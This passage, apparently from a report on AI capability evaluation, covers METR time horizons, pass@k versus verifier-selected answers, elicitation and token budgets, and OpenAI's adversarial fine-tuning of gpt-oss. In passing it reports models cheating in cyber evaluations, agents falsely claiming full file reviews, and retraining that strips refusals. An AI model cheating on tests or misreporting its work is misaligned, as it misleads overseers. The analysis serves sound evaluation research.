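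Some mistakes in a long run matter far more than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own work. An agent can correct its notes, but it usually can't take back a message. One such message might reveal a model that is trying to stay hidden.

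METR's recent evaluations show that a model can succeed impressively without meeting this standard. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR judged it probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks, although the tests were too easy to set an upper limit on its ability.

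METR (2026) judged the later Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

Small error rates are one reason a model can solve hard tasks yet fail to work reliably for weeks. Errors add up over a long job, just as they do over a 32-step attack. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot repair its errors will finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and a 200-step job about once in 28,000 attempts.

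An agent that repairs its errors is much more likely to finish. If it notices and corrects half of them, its effective success rate per step rises to 97.5%, and it finishes the 20-step job 60% of the time. If it corrects nine in ten, it finishes about 90% of the time. But repairs take extra work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long log may reflect mistakes rather than a demanding task.

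*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption but not an established law. In practice, runs tend to either turn out fine or go badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what causes the bad ones. Evaluators therefore cannot predict how an agent will do over weeks from its accuracy on separate steps alone. They also have to watch complete runs, which is slow and expensive.

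Small differences between success rates close to 100% can matter a lot. METR notes in a review of ways to measure capability that an improvement from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%. People sometimes express success rates as "nines of reliability", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. If an agent has to get 1,000 steps right in a row, its chance of finishing is 0.004% with two nines per step, 37% with three and 90% with four.

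### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how reliability changes with task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given probability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model may finish much sooner than the expert, so the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone.

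METR uses more than 100 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it hires skilled people to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each agent six runs per task, then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, *t*. The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

Here T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve is at 80% success.

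METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Someone who could retry a task and recognise a success might reasonably use the longer figure, but someone who had to trust the first result would have to give the model tasks less than a fifth as long.

Retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. Of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker whose task is one that GPT-5 failed every time would probably gain little from a few more runs.

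The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also contains less independent information than it seems to. METR (2026) explains that only two numbers, T₅₀ and β, determine the whole curve. If a model improves on the hardest tasks and stays the same on the easier ones, the fitted curve can flatten, which lowers the 80% horizon even though the model has not got worse at any task.

Extending the curve to higher reliability is riskier still. From GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds. A rival model assumes that an agent has the same risk of failure in each minute of a task. With the same 50% horizon, that model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 99% horizon of two minutes. METR's 80% horizon is only 25 minutes, so a constant risk fits GPT-5 poorly. This does not show how the risk changes during a task, because a mixture of easy and nearly impossible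 tasks could produce the same gap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves cannot distinguish these explanations, but repeated runs of the same tasks can.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. Yet METR also thinks that some jobs, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, are worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Such jobs would include much of what a model operating secretly for weeks would have to do.

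Even the 50% horizon has become hard to measure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

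Multiplying a time horizon by ten does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from two minutes to 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is within the two-to-30-minute range, where a small change in reliability can shift the horizon a lot.

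Time horizons may also be much shorter in ordinary work than on METR's well-defined tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projection of METR's trend with data on AI's performance in real work inside OpenAI and Google. The projected 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

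The comparison is weaker than these ratios suggest, because the 26.7 hours was projected from another benchmark index, not measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks people gave the agents may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could badly distort an 80% horizon. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon, but a model that succeeded at two-thirds of the remaining long tasks would still have a long 50% horizon.

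## Best-of-n sampling and recognising the right answer

Retrying can make up for a low success rate only if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. But pass@k counts a set of attempts as a success even if nobody could pick out the right one.

### From many answers to one

Best-of-n sampling is a common way to turn many answers into one:

1. The user gives the model the same task *n* times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
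2. A verifier, which may be an automatic test, another model or a human expert, scores each answer.
3. The user keeps the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

The chosen answer is right only if the model produced a right answer and the verifier then picked one:

P(chosen answer is right) = P(at least one is right) × P(a right one is chosen | at least one is right)

The first factor is pass@n, and researchers call its average over a set of problems "coverage". Multiplying the two factors gives selected performance, which is what the user gets. Selected performance equals pass@n only if the verifier always picks a right answer when there is one, so with an imperfect verifier, pass@n is an upper limit.

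At the other extreme, someone who cannot judge the answers at all has to pick one at random. If 1% of a model's answers are right, pass@1,000 is above 99.9%, but a random pick from the 1,000 is still right only 1% of the time.

### Large Language Monkeys

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how large the gap between coverage and selected performance can become. The study covered formal proofs, competitive programming, repairs to real software and two sets of mathematics word problems. For most tasks, the models produced 10,000 independent answers to each problem, but they made only up to 250 attempts at each software repair because repairs take much longer.

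Coverage kept rising over the whole range, from one answer to 10,000. A small model called Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one answer each and 7.1% with 10,000. On the software repairs, a model that fixed 15.9% of the faults in one attempt fixed 56% in 250, when the best system of the time fixed 43% in one. For many models and tasks, coverage *c* after *k* answers roughly followed this curve, where *a* and *b* are fitted constants:

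c ≈ exp(a × kᵇ)

Proof checkers and software tests could pick out the successes automatically in three of the five tasks. The mathematics word problems had no such check, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer. The first was to take the most common answer, the second was to take the one rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and the third was to take a vote among the sampled answers, weighted by their reward model scores.

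On 128 of the harder word problems, increasing the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once, from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best accuracy achieved by any selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, a gain of about one problem compared with about 20 for coverage. The paper's summary puts the plateau in selection performance at several hundred answers, though its detailed results put it nearer 100.

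Most of the right answers that were not chosen came from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to the easier word problems and found that more than 90% of it was valid. A better verifier could therefore have used that reasoning to help identify the right answers.

Majority voting stalls because sampling more answers only makes it clearer which one the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that extra answers can therefore make the result worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote among 100 answers is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right, even though about 300 of those answers are correct.

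### What an imperfect verifier does

Software tests are better verifiers than votes, but they also accept some wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models retry short programming problems until a program passed ordinary tests, then graded the passing programs on a much more thorough set. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. More attempts could not fix this, since the same tests checked each new program.

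Retrying can even make the outcome worse if a wrong answer does harm. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. The models solved the easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts went to harder problems, on which a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

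Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this limit. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers to a task that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The verifier then accepts a share *s* of all answers:

s = tp + f(1 − p)

If the user draws *n* answers and picks one at random from those the verifier accepted, the probability of ending up with a right answer is:

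(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first part is the share of accepted answers that are right, which does not depend on *n*. The second part is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

Suppose 1% of answers are right, and a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 16% of the accepted answers are right.

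| Answers drawn | Coverage | Selected performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 16% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16% |

A verifier that seems accurate can therefore leave its user with a wrong answer five times out of six. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, it could accept at most about one in every 940 wrong answers. The rarer the right answers are, the stricter the verifier has to be, so the gap between coverage and selected performance is widest for the rare successes that make pass@k look most alarming.

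If a second check made mistakes independently of the first, requiring both to accept an answer would raise the 16% to 78%. But real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models judging answers to mathematics problems. On average, they accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of using one made almost no difference. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine verdicts raised selected performance by up to 4.8 percentage points.

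A verifier can also lower the success rate by rejecting right answers. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests failed at least one solution that the problem set listed as correct. Such rejections matter most to someone with only one attempt, since someone with many can usually lose a few right answers and still succeed. In one of Iyengar's cases, an agent's first attempt at a software repair was right 32.5% of the time. Submitting that attempt only when a language model approved it lowered the success rate to 25.1%.

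Verifiers have improved since 2024. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers. Weaver picked a correct answer from 100 Llama answers on 87.7% of questions, averaged over four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Majority voting was right on 72.2%, and a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. The plateau that Brown and colleagues found was partly a limit of the selection methods of the time. But a verifier that works well in one setting may work poorly in another. When Iyengar applied Weaver's scores to a different Llama model's answers to graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, less often than an answer accepted by a single judge.

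A verifier's error rate also depends on which model writes the answers. On one set of programming problems, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Both findings can hold because a weak model writes so many wrong programs that even a small share of them can outnumber its right ones. Evaluators should measure a verifier's error rate again for each new model, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

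### Who can check the answer

Hacking exercises have a nearly perfect verifier, because a model can hardly submit the right flag without having obtained it. In real attacks, the attacker can often tell in a similar way whether the attack worked. There are exceptions, such as when defenders have set up a decoy machine to look like a valuable one.

A flag does not show whether the model cheated to get it, and models sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's cyber evaluations. The cheating would not matter to an attacker if the real target had the same shortcut.

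Answers in mathematics and programming vary more in how reliably they can be checked. Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof, as a perfect verifier. They treat software tests as imperfect because a program can pass them all and still fail on an unusual input.

A laboratory protocol is much harder to check. An expert can read it and find obvious mistakes, but a protocol that looks sound may still fail in the lab. Testing it takes an experiment, which can cost far more than generating the text. METR argues that the cost of using a model should include the experiments needed to test its output, and for a protocol they may be nearly the whole cost.

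AISI has measured how much models benefit from being told whether their answers are correct. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. After each submission, the system told the model either whether the answer was correct or only that it had been saved, depending on the condition. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmitting raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. On a set of software repairs, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback had no significant effect on success in the other three benchmarks.

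Even the gains without feedback overstate the models' performance, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, although the model was given no indication of which one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not fall on the software repairs, where models could run the code.

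In the same study, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total token budget. When one success in ten was enough, splitting the budget raised the score from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On research-level mathematics and software repairs, it added about three points. Pass@k is therefore most likely to mislead on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the gains were largest and a user would find it hardest to recognise the best answer. HealthBench's score relies on criteria that doctors wrote for each conversation, and a patient asking the question would not have them. A small pilot suggested, however, that a language model could recover much of the lost performance on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions.

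### Reporting pass@k in cybersecurity and biology

In cybersecurity, pass@k is often a fair estimate of what an attacker would obtain, provided that the attacker could realistically make *k* attempts and could recognise a success as easily as in the test. AISI told models when they had completed its cyber tasks, and an attacker inside a real network would usually find out too. A model that only lists suspected flaws in a program doesn't provide this confirmation. If one item in a list of 500 is a real flaw, someone still has to find it, whereas a working exploit shows which flaw is real.

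In biology, the useful value of *k* is the number of answers someone could test, which may be far smaller than the number a model could write. Suppose 1% of a model's protocols for some procedure would work, and a group can run only five experiments. If the group chooses protocols at random, its chance of at least one success is pass@5, or 4.9%, whether the model wrote five protocols or 5,000.

If the group includes an expert who accepts 95% of working protocols and 5% of the others, about 16% of the accepted protocols will work. Five experiments then give a 58% chance of at least one success, as long as the accepted protocols succeed or fail independently. An expert can therefore make a group much more dangerous even if most of the protocols they accept don't work. The chance of success is lower if the group lacks laboratory skill, since even a correct protocol can fail when carried out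 badly.

Biology evaluators should therefore report pass@1, along with selected performance for the kind of user they are concerned about. They could give novices and trained biologists the same set of answers, ask each group to choose, and record how often the chosen answer was right. They should also publish how many right and wrong answers each group accepted, so that readers can work out what would happen with a different model or number of experiments.

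Pass@k for a large *k* is still worth reporting as an upper limit. If it is low, even an excellent verifier would not help much in choosing among *k* answers from that set-up. If it is high, the danger depends on how well the person choosing can recognise a correct answer. Evaluators who grade protocols with a panel of specialists and a reference solution can easily forget that the novice in their threat scenario has neither.

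### When models check their own work

One objection is that this problem is going away because newer models increasingly check their own answers, so the user does not need to choose. Older evidence suggested that self-checking did not help. In the Weaver experiments, the Llama model averaged 66.9% when it verified its own 100 answers, slightly below the 68.4% it scored by giving its first answer.

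Newer agents do better, at least when they can run what they have written. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on 89 command-line tasks. They recreated and graded each agent's first complete solution, then compared the grade with what the agent's own checks had found and with the final result.

The agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time, but detected only 61% of the wrong ones and repaired about half of those they detected. GPT-5.5 detected about 50% of its errors and repaired 75% of those. Its accuracy rose from 49% on first solutions to 79% on final ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved almost as much. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, detected 70% of its errors but repaired only 24% of those. The stronger models' errors may have been harder to notice.

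These are large improvements, so the objection is partly right. But checks that a model makes during a run already count towards pass@1, so they are a reason to expect pass@1 to rise, not to assume that a user can obtain pass@100. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a budget over ten runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks, which would make sense if newer models get more out of each run.

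An agent's approval of its own work is still weak evidence that the work is correct. When GPT-5.5's checks found nothing wrong with its first solution, the solution was right 64% of the time. A user who ran the model 100 times and considered only the answers it had approved would still be choosing from a set with many wrong answers.

An agent's final report can be less reliable than the checks behind it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, its final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

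Luo and colleagues' agents could also run a program, read the error message and try again within seconds. A model writing a laboratory protocol usually cannot get this kind of feedback. Without access to a laboratory, it can reread its protocol and compare it with published work, but it cannot find out whether the procedure works. Self-checking is therefore likely to improve results in cybersecurity sooner than in laboratory biology, unless someone connects the model to equipment that can run the experiments.

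## How much effort went into eliciting the result

A better prompt, a larger budget, or a connection to laboratory equipment could improve a model's results without changing the model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and the best performance others could get from the same model.

### From rewording the prompt to retraining the model

Evaluators can change the prompt, the sampling, the tools, the scaffold, the token budget and the model itself, listed roughly from least to most expensive. A clearer prompt costs almost nothing and keeps a model from failing because it misunderstood the task. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a model 36 hacking challenges from a competition for high school students. After each failed run, the model read the log and rewrote its instructions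 for the next one, which worked better than repeating the original prompt. Less than $36 of computing could raise the success rate by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%. Part of that gain arises because the baseline is for a single run, while the higher figure counts a success in any of several runs.

Sampling a model k times and counting any success changes the measure from pass@1 to pass@k. Access to tools determines whether a test measures a model's ability to act or only its knowledge.

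A better scaffold can improve results more than a larger token budget. In *AgentXploit* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name) succeeded on 38.4% of a set of tasks built from known security flaws, and on 45.8% with four times the tokens. A purpose-built system, in which one agent looked for weaknesses and another tried to exploit them, succeeded on 59.3%. Codex succeeded on 46.3% when it had the same token cap as that system.

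Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training on chosen examples, so the resulting score describes what someone able to retrain the model could get from it. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their model on just 33 of its own successful runs, and it improved on challenges it had not seen. But longer training made its attempts less varied, which lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in many tries. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the gains from fine-tuning and repeated attempts will add up.

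Elicitation methods can rank differently depending on whether effort is measured in labor or money. A good scaffold can take engineers weeks to build, while raising the token budget takes money but very little work.

### Which failures could someone else easily fix?

METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring evaluators to do all of that work first. Evaluators who follow them:

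1. Give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best scaffold available.
2. Run it on a development set of tasks, read the failed runs and fix what they can.
3. Continue until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.
4. Run the model on a separate test set.
5. Correct any failures there that have an easy fix, and let the others stand.

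METR calls a failure spurious if a small change would fix it on almost any task. Refusals count as spurious, as do bugs that cut off the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR also recognises failures that involve trade-offs, as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might worsen its performance on others.

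When evaluators find a spurious failure in the test set, they may fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. This suits METR's purpose, but a "success" in the final score may then be a run in which the model failed. Such a score cannot support the claim that the model did something once unless the evaluators also report how many runs they corrected.

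A development score far above the score on the separate test set is a sign that the scaffold works only on the tasks its builders practised on. METR warns about erratic results, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task. It also warns about occasional successes on very hard tasks, because a lucky guess may be enough to pass them. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one.

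In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder Beth Barnes describes this kind of evaluation as closer to a protocol than to a benchmark. It is laborious, though METR's *Resources* suggests that a small, experienced team could do it within a month. Evaluators can overstate the model's ability by treating a real failure as spurious, or understate it by treating a spurious failure as real. When METR published its guidelines, it called them informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

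### Larger token budgets

For years, extra budget mostly made cyber evaluations more expensive, because models soon got stuck. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of their private set of cyber tasks, with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens a run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a run so that the model could keep track of it. The models' ability to use larger budgets accounts for the 8% of AISI's tasks that they solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

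In AISI's tests, success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the model would need around 650 million tokens to reach 50%.

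Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. At $10 a run, five runs on each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking challenges would cost about $3,550, so cost is a weak reason for a developer to stop at 2 million tokens.

AISI and Irregular tested only cyber tasks, and could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. They did enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

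The smooth average also hides what happens on a single task. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs to succeed at a given task falls in a fairly narrow range. Larger budgets raise the average mainly because they allow the model to complete more tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget under 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped Mythos Preview at 10 million, it would probably have recorded ten failures in ten runs, and another hundred runs would have made little difference.

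The token budget also changes time horizons. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the leading models' 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 2-hour figure may be too low, because evaluators often get results for small budgets by checking which long runs had already succeeded at an earlier point, and an agent that knew its budget was small might work differently. Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point about METR's cost curves in a comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*.

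McFadyen and colleagues extended the comparison beyond cybersecurity. They raised the usual token budgets on five benchmarks and checked whether each of six models was still improving at the new limit. They counted a model as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | New limit | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
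|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Two of six |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Four of six |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |

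The last column counts a model if it was still improving either with or without feedback on its answers. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems.

In cybersecurity, all ten models tested on the short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could get no further and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was already completing most of the steps.

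A score that stays flat as the token budget grows may still reflect the set-up. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, long before it ran out of tokens. More tokens would not have helped those runs, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards new ideas might have. A model that does run out of tokens may also gain little from a larger budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly used up its tokens, yet a much larger budget barely raised its score on Cybench. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra spending helped models attack on Cybench but did not meaningfully improve their results on a defensive exercise.

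McFadyen and colleagues also asked what newer models do better. They counted a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeded in at least two of five runs, to rule out lucky successes. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on five, but they used fewer tokens per solution on only four. A small fixed budget therefore tends to hide more of a new model's capability than an old one's.

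### When elicitation supplies the ability

A weak model can complete a hard task with enough help, because the helper has done the difficult part. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) separates eliciting a capability from creating one by what a model can practically produce within a limited budget. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour already within that budget more frequent, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach. The classification therefore depends on the budget. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in one of every 1,000 runs before training and in half of its runs afterwards. Training only made the model more reliable for someone who could run it several thousand times, but it practically created the ability for someone who could run it only ten times.

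Another approach is to measure how much the model has to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, record how badly the model predicts each training example just before it learns from it. This error, or loss, can be measured in bits. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*, *n* is the number of examples and *L* is the trained model's average loss on new examples, then the excess description length is:

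EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Suppose a model's loss starts at 5 bits and ends at 1 bit after 100 examples. If it drops to 1 bit after the first example, the EDL is 4 bits. If it falls steadily over all 100, the EDL is 200 bits. The improvement is the same, but the model probably already had the ability in the first case and had to learn it in the second. A low EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because a model can also improve quickly at first by learning the format of the answers.

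*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and reports that a single example can often elicit much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the improvement available from fine-tuning. So few weights can't hold much new skill, so the models must already have had most of what they needed.

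The same reasoning applies when testing whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge that its developer trained it to forget. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) retrained models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. The models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy. The retraining data did not include the tested facts, so the knowledge had only been hidden. An attacker with few resources may be able to uncover hidden knowledge, whereas teaching a model something new takes more data and expertise.

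Most disputes about help are about whether it contains part of the answer. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to add facts that would be useful on every task, such as the date or how the tools work. If a model fails because it lacks a hint that matters only for one task, METR counts that as a real failure. Purpose-built tools can meet the same standard. *AgentXploit* splits work between two agents, which is useful against many targets, but a tool that already contained the exploit for one target would supply the hardest step.

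Expert guidance is harder to classify, because an expert responds to what the model has just done. An expert who says "Check that assumption again" only when the model is wrong is giving away part of the answer, even though the advice sounds general. Giving the same expert a weaker model would help show how much the expert contributed. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing no outside help, so any improvement had to come from the model and the computing power.

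### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

Fine-tuning a model on dangerous data can reveal an ability it already has or give it a new one. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

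OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero. This removed an obstacle without teaching the model any biology. They then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist biology data. Because it was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. That is closer to supplying an ability than to removing an obstacle, since a stronger model helped make the training data.

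On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. The model remained worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

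Training on 264 hacking challenges achieved much less. On professional-level challenges the improvement was within the margin of error, and on five simulated networks every model tested, including o3, scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 tries at each. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay unseen on a live network.

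OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. The evidence for this conclusion is better than testing only the released model would have provided. Wallace and colleagues also reported results for a version with only its refusals removed, so readers can see what each stage of training added. But they used fairly little data and simple scaffolds, and did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

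METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. Four of METR's six most urgent requests concerned elicitation, and OpenAI met all four. OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for rating a model High, saying only that it had internal thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how close the retrained model came to that rating. OpenAI's question was also narrow. It left out, for example, the case of a biology company that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

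### Matching the attacker's effort

Evaluators can always try more elicitation, so they need a rule for when to stop. One proposal is to stop once they have matched the effort of a plausible attacker. Wei and colleagues fix a computing budget and ask how far an attacker could get with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they show that their elicitation matches that of likely attackers. It gave one developer half marks for listing suitable methods, including fine-tuning, without connecting them to any particular attacker.

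The proposal usefully makes evaluators specify which attackers they are worried about. A novice using a chatbot may have only prompts and retries. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, and someone attacking a live system may get only one attempt, so repeated sampling would overstate the danger. But one attacker's effort is a poor guide when a model has millions of users, because thousands of people will try different prompts and tools, and whoever finds one that works can share it. The evaluator also has to match the attacker's skill, which an outside tester with a week of access cannot do for a state intelligence service by buying more tokens.

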